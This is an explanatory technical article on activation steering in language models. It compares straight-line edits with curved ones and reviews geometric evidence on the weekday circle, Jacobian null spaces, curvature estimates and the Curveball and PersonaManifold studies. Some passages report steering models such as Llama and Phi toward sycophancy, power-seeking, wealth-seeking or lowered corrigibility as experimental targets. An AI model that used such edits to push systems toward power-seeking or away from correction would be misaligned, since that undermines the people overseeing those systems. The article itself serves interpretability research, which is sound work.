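# Local geometry of activation steering: flat and curved feature subspaces in neural networks

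## Steering a network, and what "flat" and "curved" can mean

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, without changing its trained weights or the input. Researchers use it to make language models flatter users less, refuse more often or invent fewer facts. They also use it to study how networks work, because if editing some internal quantity changes the answer in the expected way, that is evidence about what the quantity encodes. Both uses assume that the edited network still works roughly as it does on ordinary text. That depends partly on geometry, meaning where the activations for a concept lie and where the edit moves them.

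### Activations, feature directions and the straight edit

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. The network is a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, written h below. The network computes its probabilities for the next token from the final vector.

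To steer, a researcher first needs a feature direction: a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to some property of the text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gets one from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, by subtracting one activation from the other. A single subtraction also picks up every accidental difference between the two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each of their pairs was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one letter for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for its opposite. They took the activation at the letter and computed

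v = average over all pairs of [ h(question, matching letter) − h(question, opposite letter) ].

This is a difference-of-means vector. The edit is then

h′ = h + a·v,

where the number a sets the strength. As a grows, h′ moves along a straight line, hence "linear steering". The method has not changed much since: *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the same average and the same addition at one layer and one position, with random vectors of equal length as a control, since any push of that size might disturb the output somehow.

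Panickssery and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a sycophancy vector. They asked Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, what it thought of eating only dessert at every meal. With the vector added at layer 13 and a = 2, the model called it a great idea. With a = −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. Single examples like this slightly overstate how well the method works. On held-out multiple-choice questions in the larger 13B model, a corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, but the sycophancy vector, which should also have raised it, lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers reduced the quality of the text, so the experimenters used small values of a.

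A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without anyone choosing the concept beforehand. It is a small auxiliary network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of dictionary vectors used. Each dictionary vector is an SAE feature, and a researcher works out afterwards what it stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active. In the best-known case, described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet pushed the model's text towards the bridge.

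### Why straight edits seemed natural

The usual justification for linear steering is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, rests its account of why they work on this hypothesis. Suppose that an activation really is a sum

h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

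where each W is a fixed feature direction and each x says how strongly that feature is present. Raising x₁ by a, with everything else held still, gives h + a·W₁. So the straight line is exactly the path along which one feature changes alone, and its direction is the same for every input.

That argument has two gaps even if the sum is right. First, later layers may measure feature 2 by taking the dot product of h with W₂. Adding a·W₁ shifts that measurement by a·(W₁·W₂), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists perpendicular directions among the hypothesis's ideal properties and notes that real directions are rarely perfectly perpendicular. Second, x₁ takes only certain values on natural text, and a large enough a pushes it past all of them. Incoherent text at high steering strength therefore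 doesn't prove that anything is curved.

The hypothesis has a weak version (some features are directions) and a strong one (all are), and only the strong one is easy to refute. The early evidence came from word embeddings, vectors for single words, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Lee and colleagues point out that one popular set of embeddings, GloVe, scored 75% on the first analogy tests of this kind but under 30% on a larger benchmark. How well the hypothesis holds also depends on how one defines the feature. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers trained to tell black stones from white reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while those trained to tell "my" stones from "yours" reached 99%. The mathematical results that support the hypothesis cover only the last layer, and most steering happens well before it. Lee and colleagues find that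 a large share of the literature nonetheless takes the hypothesis as a working assumption to justify using linear tools, which is reasonable if it is treated as a rule of thumb rather than a proven result.

### The weekday circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard counterexample to the strong version. It grouped similar SAE features and looked at the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group represented the days of the week, in calendar order around a circle, and another represented the months. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, as a location splits into latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. The circle also affects the models'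 answers. On questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of it to its average over all the prompts, since other parts might have interfered with the edit. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

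A fixed steering vector cannot move every day of the week to the next if the days lie on a circle. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. The vector from Monday to Tuesday should also take Thursday to Friday, but adding it to Thursday gives a point outside the circle, 1.76 from the centre, at an angle slightly back towards Wednesday. The difference-of-means vector for "one day later", averaged over the whole week, is zero because the steps around a closed loop sum to zero. The vector between two chosen days does reach the target day, but the straight path may pass far from any day on the way. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday, for example, is only 0.22 from the centre.

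### Three questions about flatness

The weekday circle invites the word "curved", and the literature uses "flat" and "curved" for at least three different matters.

**What shape do the natural activations have?** Researchers call the surface near which a concept's activations lie on natural inputs the activation manifold, and they call an activation away from natural ones off-manifold. A set of activations is flat if it lies in a straight line, a plane or a higher-dimensional linear subspace. The dimension has to be stated, because any curve lies in some flat space if that space is large enough. Engels and colleagues count the weekday circle as linear in one sense, because it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace (a plane), and non-linear in another, because that subspace is not a line. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, agree that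 a linear feature need not be one-dimensional. A straight steering edit can stay inside the plane and still leave the circle. In what follows, a concept's activations count as curved when they bend within the smallest linear subspace that holds them.

Even calling the shape a circle goes beyond the data, which are mostly seven clusters, one for each day of the week. Engels and colleagues found almost nothing between neighbouring days, apart from small shifts for phrases like "very late on Monday", so most of any curve drawn through the clusters is interpolation.

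Some authors also call a direction flat when an edit along it barely changes the output. This sense of "flat" need not have anything to do with the shape the activations form. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a closed curve through the weekday activations at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much small changes there altered a late layer. Along the curve, sensitivity was low near each day and high between days. It also stayed low past a day, further out from the centre and off the curve. An edit that follows the curve can therefore have a larger effect than one that leaves it.

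**Is straight-line distance the right measure of change?** On the idealised circle, Thursday is 2.25 times as far from Monday as Tuesday is in a straight line, and 3 times as far along the arc. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures of distance. Linear steering assumes the first, straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Under the second, a density-based distance, routes are shorter when they pass through regions with many natural activations. The third, a pullback metric, measures the distance between two activations by how much the output changes between them. Each measure has its own shortest paths, or geodesics, so choosing a measure amounts to choosing a steering path.

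The network's computation also does not always depend on Euclidean lengths and angles. At the output, the probability of a token y depends on the dot product λ·γ(y) between the final activation λ and a vector γ(y) that the network stores for that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change of coordinates that uses an invertible matrix A to replace λ with the inverse transpose of A times λ, and γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀). The dot product becomes λ·γ(y) − λ·γ₀. The extra term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the network turns scores into probabilities. The change therefore preserves every output but can considerably alter the lengths of activations and the angles between them.

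Such a change of coordinates keeps lines straight and planes flat, as Yao and colleagues note. It can turn a circle into an ellipse, but not into a straight line. A direction with exactly zero effect also keeps zero effect. However, claims that one direction is more sensitive than another per unit of length depend on the coordinates, because the change alters the units. How freely the coordinates can be changed varies with the place in the network. Yao and colleagues show that vectors inside the attention mechanism can undergo any invertible change of this sort without affecting the residual stream.

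### Two readings of "behaviour is preserved"

Saying that an edit preserved the network's behaviour may mean that the output did not change. The activation is then on a plateau, a neighbourhood in which edits change the later layers or the output by less than a stated threshold. The same claim may instead mean that the output changed as intended while the rest of the network kept working normally. The edited activation is then in the normal operating region, where later layers compute from it as they do on natural inputs, whatever the output is. Steering requires the second property rather than the first, because a steering edit that stays on the plateau has failed.

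Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a circuit small enough to check by hand, and it separates the two readings in both directions. An activation of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
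- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The class A mean minus the class B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to a class B activation should turn it into class A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
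| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both edits produce the intended class, but only the first does so through normal downstream computation. No natural input produces the activation (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), yet it gives the three units exactly the values they take for a natural member of class A. The output has changed, so there is no plateau. With (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation.

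The same circuit also contains the opposite case, an edit that leaves the output unchanged but replaces the normal computation with an abnormal one. Moving in a straight line from the natural class A activation (0, 1, 1, 0) towards (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) lowers unit 2 from 0.5 to 0 and raises unit 3 from 0 to 0.5, while the score stays at exactly 0.5 throughout. Grant and colleagues add a further layer to show why this matters. When unit 3 is active, a signal from elsewhere in the network can flip the decision at a strength that would be harmless on natural inputs.

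They chose these weights by hand, so the toy circuit shows only that this can happen. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for the same effect in unmodified language models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on individual units working outside their natural range. The share was about 30% in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, where they kept the edit away from the main directions of natural variation.

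## What geometry predicts for a small straight edit

The shape of the activation manifold determines how far a straight edit takes an activation from the natural ones, and the later layers determine how much the edit changes the output. A short calculation gives each of these for a small enough edit. The edit replaces an activation h with h + e·v, where v has length 1 and e is the distance moved.

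### Leaving the curve

A smooth curve looks like a straight line when viewed closely enough around a point. That line is the tangent at the point. Directions along it are tangent directions, and directions perpendicular to it are normal directions. A curved surface has a tangent plane instead of a line, and its higher-dimensional counterparts have higher-dimensional flat tangent spaces. Activation space has thousands of dimensions, so a curve in it has one tangent direction and thousands of independent normal directions at each point.

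*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes how sharply a curve bends at a point using the circle that fits it most closely there. The radius r of that circle is the radius of curvature, and the curvature is 1/r. A nearly straight curve has a very large r.

Now take a step of length e along the tangent of a circle. The radius and the step are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so the new point lies √(r² + e²) from the centre and misses the circle by

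√(r² + e²) − r ≈ e²/(2r).

The approximation is good while e is well below r. Halving a tangent step cuts the miss to about a quarter. A step of the same length straight outwards, along a normal direction, misses by the whole of e. The squared term also appears for other smooth surfaces. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe a smooth surface near any chosen point by its height above the tangent space. The height and its slope are both zero at that point, so the surface's departure from the tangent space starts with the squared term.

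On the idealised weekday circle, with radius 1 and seven equally spaced days, the exact distances are these:

| Edit, starting from Monday | Where it ends |
|---|---|
| 0.1 along the tangent | 0.005 outside the circle |
| 0.5 along the tangent | 0.118 outside |
| 0.87 along the tangent (the straight-line distance to Tuesday) | 0.32 outside |
| 0.1 straight towards Tuesday | 0.04 inside |
| Halfway to Tuesday | 0.10 inside |
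| 0.1 straight towards Thursday | 0.10 inside |
| Halfway to Thursday | 0.78 inside |

The rows for Tuesday and Thursday matter more in practice, because a difference-of-means vector between two days points along the chord, the straight line from one day to the other, and not along the tangent. At Monday, the chord to Tuesday is 26° from the tangent, and the chord to Thursday is 77° from it. The chord to Thursday is therefore nearly normal to the circle, so a small step along it moves off the circle by nearly the full length of the step. The e²/(2r) estimate does not apply to steps along either chord, however small.

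The ring in a real model is close to this idealisation. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found neighbouring days 44° to 60° apart in one set of prompts (equal spacing would give 51°), and about 0.90 radii apart in web text. But the real ring is thick, with activations for the same day scattered around their mean by 0.65 radii in the web text. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. Subtracting that shift left 0.23 radii.

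A miss of 0.005 is negligible compared with a spread of 0.23. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is only 0.10 inside the curve, but it is 0.43 from the nearest day, nearly twice the spread. It is therefore on-manifold if the manifold is the fitted curve, but probably off-manifold if the manifold is the seven clusters. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is off-manifold by either definition, since the nearest day is 0.81 away.

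### Changing the output

Let F be the function that takes an activation at the edited layer to the network's output scores. For a small step,

F(h + e·v) = F(h) + e·Jv + terms in e² and higher powers.

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each score and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one score changes with one coordinate, and Jv gives the rate at which each score changes as the activation moves along v. Two simultaneous edits first interact in the e² terms, so a first-order calculation just adds their effects.

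The directions v with Jv = 0 form the null space of J. A step along one of them leaves the scores unchanged to first order, whether it leads towards natural activations or away from them. The null space has dimension d − rank(J), where d is the number of coordinates and the rank is the number of independent ways the scores can respond.

The size of the null space depends on which scores one counts. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, look for a single vector that changes the answer scores of several multiple-choice questions by prescribed amounts when added to the activations of each. Forty questions with four options each give 160 scores. An activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates, so at least 3,424 independent directions leave all 160 scores unchanged to first order. A whole vocabulary has more scores than the activation has coordinates, so counting alone no longer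 guarantees that any such direction exists.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the rank is less than d in practice. If so, steering vectors are not unique, because v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect for any v₀ in the null space. The algebra is sound, but their experiments test the claim about rank only indirectly. They added random unit vectors perpendicular to v in two language models and found that ratings of the generated text moved by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. A random vector in thousands of dimensions overlaps only slightly with any few sensitive directions, so one would expect a small effect even without an exact null space. They also estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of the activations. Covariance shows where natural activations vary, but J may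 still respond to directions in which they hardly vary.

In Llama models, the final activation's own direction is a null direction, because the model divides that activation by its root-mean-square size before computing the scores. Multiplying the activation by ten therefore leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the division, even if no text would produce an activation of that length.

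Along most null directions, the scores stay nearly constant only over short distances. The activations that produce exactly the same scores form a surface, and the null space is only tangent to it. If the surface curves, a straight step of length e leaves it by about e²/(2r), where r is now the radius of curvature of this surface. Tan and colleagues therefore recompute the Jacobian along the path.

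Whether an edit leaves the manifold is a separate question from whether it changes the output. For example, the weekday circle could lie in the plane z = 0 of a three-dimensional space, with Monday at (1, 0, 0). If the output is the coordinate y, an edit that lifts Monday by 100 units in z moves it far off the circle but leaves the output unchanged. If the output is the coordinate z, an edit can move Monday through all seven days without changing the output, while a lift of only 0.1 changes it.

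Training may partly link the geometry of activations to the network's response. According to *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026), gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding terms built from the activations that enter it. The learned part of J therefore responds mainly to directions within the linear span of those activations, while directions outside the span act through what remains of the random initial weights. This gives some reason to expect weak responses far from natural activations. The argument doesn't cover a step towards the centre of the weekday circle, because that step leaves the circle but stays within the span.

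An edit that holds the concept fixed can still fall outside the null space. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes sideways edits that made the models' behaviour worse even though they kept the activation's length and its component along the concept direction constant.

### Why a readable quantity may not be steerable

Finding a quantity by a linear formula is often taken as a licence to steer it linearly. A counterexample comes from *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Suppose that the activation for a quantity t is

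φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t),

a helix that winds around the first axis. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the coordinates. Here, a weight of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the others recovers t exactly. Moving along the curve from t to t + δ, however, requires adding

(δ, cos(t + δ) − cos t, sin(t + δ) − sin t),

and this vector depends on t. For half a turn, δ = π, it is (π, −2, 0) from t = 0 and (π, 2, 0) from t = π. The tangent turns as well. It points along (1, 0, 1) at t = 0 and along (1, 0, −1) at t = π, and these are perpendicular, so a vector tangent to the curve at one point is normal to it half a turn later. Only a whole number of turns has a fixed vector, (2π, 0, 0) or a multiple of it, since the cosine and sine then return to their old values.

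Averaging the half-turn vector over all starting points gives (π, 0, 0), which points in the probe's direction. Adding it to the activation at t = 0 gives (π, 1, 0). The probe returns π, as intended, but the activation is now 2 units from the nearest point of the helix, a distance equal to the helix's diameter. The probe constrains only one weighted sum, while moving along the curve also requires the right values in all the perpendicular coordinates.

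Whether such an edit changes the behaviour again depends on J. If later layers use only the first coordinate, the output is the same as for t = π, and if they use only the other two, it stays at its value for t = 0. Checking the edit with the probe would show complete success in both cases.

The same paper gives real examples of both kinds from the robot network MolmoBot. The activations for wrist angle trace an open arc as the joint turns through its range, from −172.8° to +172.8°. The direction that advances the angle depends on the current angle, so no single vector advances it throughout the range. The activations for gripper position fill a nearly undistorted three-dimensional flat space. A given movement of the gripper shifts the activation by roughly the same vector wherever it starts, so a fixed vector ought to work.

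### How small is small?

To use the e²/(2r) estimate, one must know e and r in the same units, and papers seldom report steering strengths in a form that allows this. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that activation lengths vary so much between layers and models that a fixed strength may be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another, so it expresses the edit as a fraction of the activation's own length and tries fractions from 0 to 1. If a concept's radius of curvature were a fifth of that length, a fraction of 0.1 would be the 0.5 step in the table, and a fraction of 1 would be a step of five radii, which misses the circle by 4.1 radii. The actual ratio has to be measured for each concept at each layer. The dependence on curvature and step size does appear on the synthetic manifolds in *Curveball Steering* (2026), where researchers control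 both. Straight edits strayed further as strength grew, and their disadvantage against a curved method increased with curvature.

The expansion of F is accurate only within a limited range, and knowing the manifold is not enough to find that range. In the toy circuit of Grant and colleagues, all three units are inactive at the natural class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0), so J is zero there and, to first order, no edit has any effect. The score does stay at zero for the first two thirds of the way along the difference-of-means vector, until unit 3 switches on.

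In real networks, the Jacobian also changes along the path of the edit. On the weekday ring, Gupta and colleagues found that sensitivity to a tangent step rises 3.7-fold between days, so an estimate from J at Monday would be too low for most of the route to Tuesday. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), small edits that rotated the activations raised the prediction error 42.9 times as much as edits of equal size that changed only their length. For edits at least ten times as large, the ratio averaged 1.69. It would have stayed constant if first-order terms had dominated at every edit size.

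Some of this non-linearity can arise without a curved manifold or a deep network. Suppose that steering raises each token's score in proportion to the strength. A token's probability then grows only while its score rises faster than the probability-weighted average rate. As the strength increases, the fastest-rising tokens gain probability and raise that average, so a token with a middling rate first gains probability and then loses it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this kind of rise and fall, and places the useful range of strengths below the point where probability concentrates on a few tokens.

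A few works put a number on the limit. *FishBack* (2026) derives a radius within which third-order terms stay below a chosen fraction of the second-order change in the output probabilities. The radius is proportional to the weakest second-order response among the directions considered, so it shrinks to nothing as these approach the null space, which is where one would most like a guarantee. A LessWrong post, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, takes the slope g, the second derivative c and the third derivative k of the prediction error along a direction, and solves

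|c|·e/2 + |k|·e²/6 = τ·|g|

for e, with the tolerance τ usually at 0.5. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, this radius correlated with the measured one at 0.49 to 0.80. When the post's author added each direction at a multiplier of 1, the response failed the test of linearity on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method.

Steering can still work well outside that radius. On a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, the standard strength was between 3.1 and 53.7 times the radius, depending on the tolerance. Steering at that strength removed more of the knowledge than edits kept within the radius, and damaged the model's other abilities less.

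## Measuring the shape of unedited activations

The estimate e²/(2r) needs a radius of curvature, and researchers can look for one without steering. They run a model on ordinary text, record the activations at one layer and study the resulting cloud of points. Two papers from March 2026 did this, and their results seem to disagree. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) found that small neighbourhoods are flat to about one part in 100,000. *Curveball Steering* reports many pairs of activations for which the shortest path along the surface is much longer than the straight line.

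### Fitting a plane to the neighbours

One way to measure bending near an activation h is to run principal component analysis (PCA) on its k nearest neighbours. PCA finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the points vary along them. The first m directions span a flat space that serves as an estimate of the tangent space, and the share of the neighbours' variance outside that space is used as the measure of bending.

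On a circle of radius r, suppose the neighbours spread evenly along a short arc that reaches a distance s to either side of h. A neighbour at distance x departs from the tangent line by about x²/(2r). The variance of these departures is s⁴/(45r²), the variance along the line is s²/3, and so

leftover share ≈ s²/(15r²).

The leftover share therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood as much as on the curvature. A leftover share of 1/100,000 means that s is about 1.2% of r. A tightly curved concept would also pass this test if its neighbours were close enough.

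A second way to estimate curvature is to fit planes at two nearby activations and measure the angle between them. On a circle, the tangent turns by s/r radians over an arc of length s, so dividing the angle by the distance gives the curvature, 1/r. But sampling error also tilts the planes, so planes fitted to two small samples from the same flat set will point in slightly different directions.

Mabrok applied both estimates to six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and about 1,800 activations per layer. The leftover share was on the order of 1/100,000 at every layer, and the rate of rotation stayed bounded. The bounded rate is weak evidence because any finite sample would produce one. Two planes can differ by at most 90°, and the distance between distinct points is never zero.

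The leftover share is harder to interpret because 1,800 points are very few for a surface that may have about 20 dimensions. Mabrok also estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on the surface. One estimator compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more nearly equal as the dimension rises. Its estimates peaked at 19 to 22 in all six models, although their activations have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. If 1,800 points filled a 20-dimensional ball evenly, a smaller ball around the centre would need 80% of the full radius to contain 20 of them. Halving the smaller ball's radius and still catching 20 points would take a sample about a million times as large. Real activations clump, so their neighbours are probably closer than this, but perhaps not close enough to count as local.

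If the neighbourhoods were that wide, a leftover of 1/100,000 would imply a radius of curvature dozens of times the size of the whole cloud, and the layer would be flat for all practical purposes. Another possible explanation is that the fitted plane had too many dimensions. Measured from their own mean, k neighbours span at most k − 1 dimensions, so a plane with k − 1 dimensions can fit them exactly, whatever their shape. A plane with too few dimensions makes flat data look curved. For example, a 10-dimensional plane misses half the variance of points scattered evenly through a flat 20-dimensional space. Mabrok reports neither the number of neighbours, k, nor the dimension of the plane, m.

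The remainder is also suspiciously small next to the scatter of real activations. It implies that a typical neighbour lies 0.3% of the neighbourhood's spread from the plane, whereas Gupta and colleagues still found a scatter of 0.23 radii around each weekday after removing the effect of the preceding words. The comparison is loose because they studied a different model and a different set of directions. Mabrok suggests checking the dimension estimate by repeating it at several neighbourhood sizes. Doing the same for the remainder would help to explain it, because the share due to curvature grows fourfold when the neighbourhood doubles in size, while the share due to random scatter off the surface shrinks.

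### Paths across the cloud

The geodesic ratio compares more distant points. It divides the length of the shortest path along the surface by the straight-line distance. For two points on a circle separated by an angle θ, in radians, it is

θ / (2 sin(θ/2)).

On the idealised weekday circle, this method gives 1.0004 for points a tenth of a radius apart along the arc, 1.03 for neighbouring days, 1.38 for Monday and Thursday, and 1.57 for opposite points. The same circle can therefore look flat by the first method and curved by this one. Mabrok's theory is consistent with both results, because a straight line approximates the geodesic between points that are close enough but may not do so between distant ones.

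In practice the surface is unknown, so the path along it has to be estimated from the data. A common method links each point to its nearest neighbours and finds the shortest chain of links between two points. These chains zigzag, so they overestimate the path's length. If the points form a flat square grid and each is linked to its four nearest neighbours, the shortest chain between opposite corners is 1.41 times as long as the diagonal, however fine the grid is. A ratio of path length to straight-line distance above 1 is therefore weak evidence of curvature unless it exceeds the ratio for flat data with the same number of points, dimensions and links.

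The Curveball researchers learned a measure of distance instead. For each dataset, they trained several variational autoencoders. Each has an encoder that compresses an activation into a short code z, and a decoder that turns the code back into an activation. The decoder's outputs form a surface in activation space. A small step dz in the code then has the squared length

dzᵀ JᵀJ dz,

where J is the decoder's Jacobian. This is a pullback metric, but it measures change in the reconstructed activation rather than in the language model's output. The researchers averaged it over the decoders and added a term for uncertainty, which lengthens paths through regions where the decoders disagree. They then adjusted the intermediate points of each path to find a short route. They did this for 500 random pairs of activations in each of four datasets, on self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and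 corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Many ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between concepts.

These ratios don't establish curvature, because the denominator is the straight-line distance between the two codes, not between the two activations. If a decoder multiplies every code by 3, its surface is flat, but every ratio is 3. If it multiplies one code coordinate by 10 and leaves another unchanged, the surface is still flat, but the ratios range from 1 to 10. Training pushes the codes towards a spread of about 1 whatever the scale of the activations, so there is no reason to expect a ratio of 1 from flat data. *Curveball Steering* treats a ratio near 1 as the prediction of the linear representation hypothesis, but linearity predicts this only if the decoder also preserves distances. Dividing by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations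 would remove this problem.

The learned metric comes from earlier work on image generators, which turn a short code into a picture. In *Latent Space Oddity*, first released in 2017, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg studied the curvature of such models. They asked, much as steering research does, whether a straight line between two codes corresponds to a short path through natural pictures or whether the decoder bends and stretches it. An image generator's decoder is part of the model under study, but the decoder in the Curveball analysis is an auxiliary network fitted to the language model's activations, so some of the bending may come from the decoder and not from the language model.

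Scale could still explain why the two papers disagree, since Mabrok looked at neighbours and the Curveball researchers looked at random pairs. But the papers also use different models and texts, Mabrok's neighbourhoods may not have been small, and the Curveball ratios may reflect stretching. Neither number reliably measures curvature, so the papers may not conflict. A direct test would plot the ratio, with the right denominator, against the distance between points in a single set of activations.

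### Curveball steering on synthetic and real activations

The steering method in the same paper doesn't depend on those ratios. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which in effect extends each activation with products of its coordinates and then runs PCA on the extended vectors. For an activation (x, y) and degree 2, the extended vector contains x, y, x², xy and y², each with a fixed weight. Write φ(h) for the position of h in the resulting space and u for the direction from one class mean to the other in that space. The edit is

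h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + a·u) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))].

A straight step in the extended space becomes a curved one in activation space. The mapping back, φ⁻¹, is only approximate, so the term in square brackets restores whatever part of the activation is lost in mapping it to the extended space and back. With degree 1, the method reduces to linear steering with ordinary PCA. The researchers used degrees 2 and 3.

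They first tested curved steering on synthetic data. They placed two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, so that a larger κ meant more curvature, and mapped them into 512 dimensions with a random linear map. They varied κ from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20. Linear and curved steering performed about equally below κ = 2, but linear steering broke down beyond about κ = 8 as its edits left the surface. Above κ = 10, curved edits strayed about a third as far from the surface as linear ones. Curved steering was competitive or better at approaching the target class in 72.9% of all settings.

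The threshold of 8 depends on the strength of the edits, and with weaker edits the trouble would start at a higher curvature. Before the random map, a sphere with κ = 8 has a radius of 1.25, so its curvature by the usual definition is 0.8, and a step of length 20 would be 16 radii long. Part of the advantage also comes from how the synthetic tests were set up. In them, φ⁻¹ returned a weighted average of recorded points, which stays among those points at any strength, and the researchers measured straying by the distance to the nearest recorded points.

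The language-model results are more mixed than the consistent improvement described in the paper's summary. The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini, a small model from Microsoft. For the first four concepts below, the numbers are percentage-point increases in the probability of the matching answer. For the last four, they are increases in a score out of 100 that another language model gave the text.

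| Concept | Phi, linear | Phi, curved | Llama, linear | Llama, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

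Curved steering does better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, linear steering does better in five, and one is a tie. Each method sometimes wins by a very large margin. On Phi, linear steering hardly changed any of the four multiple-choice behaviours, which might be because the activations are curved, but the linear edits may also have been too weak for that model.

The researchers also split the corrigibility activations in Llama into clusters and computed a difference-of-means vector for each. These vectors pointed in substantially different directions from the vector for the whole dataset. So the best direction may well depend on where the activation starts, but separate clusters would be enough to explain this without a smooth curve.

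### Personas and the distance ratio

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) applied the neighbour-graph method to personality in *PersonaManifold*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B about 2,000 written personas, a quarter of them literary characters, and asked the models 40 questions under each persona. They represented a persona by the average activation at the end of its answers, minus the same average for the model without a persona. Averaging removes most of the variation between questions, so these points may not be close to any single activation. The estimated dimension of the set of points was 15 to 23.

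They linked each persona to roughly 75 to 115 neighbours, five times the estimated dimension. To measure a link, they divided the length of a step along each direction by about √λ, where λ is the variance of nearby personas along that direction, so uncommon changes of personality count as long ones. A path can therefore be long because it bends or because it runs along directions in which nearby personas vary little, so this ratio mixes curvature with stretching, as the Curveball ratio does.

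To see whether the distances meant anything, Xu and colleagues asked which of two personas behaved more like a third. They measured behaviour from answers to 150 questions about concrete situations, and counted how often each distance ranked the two correctly. Guessing would score 50%. In Llama, the results were as follows:

| Distance | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% |
| Straight line, with directions rescaled by their variance | 64.3% |
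| Neighbour graph, ordinary link lengths | 63.8% |
| Isomap, a standard graph-based method | 65.8% |
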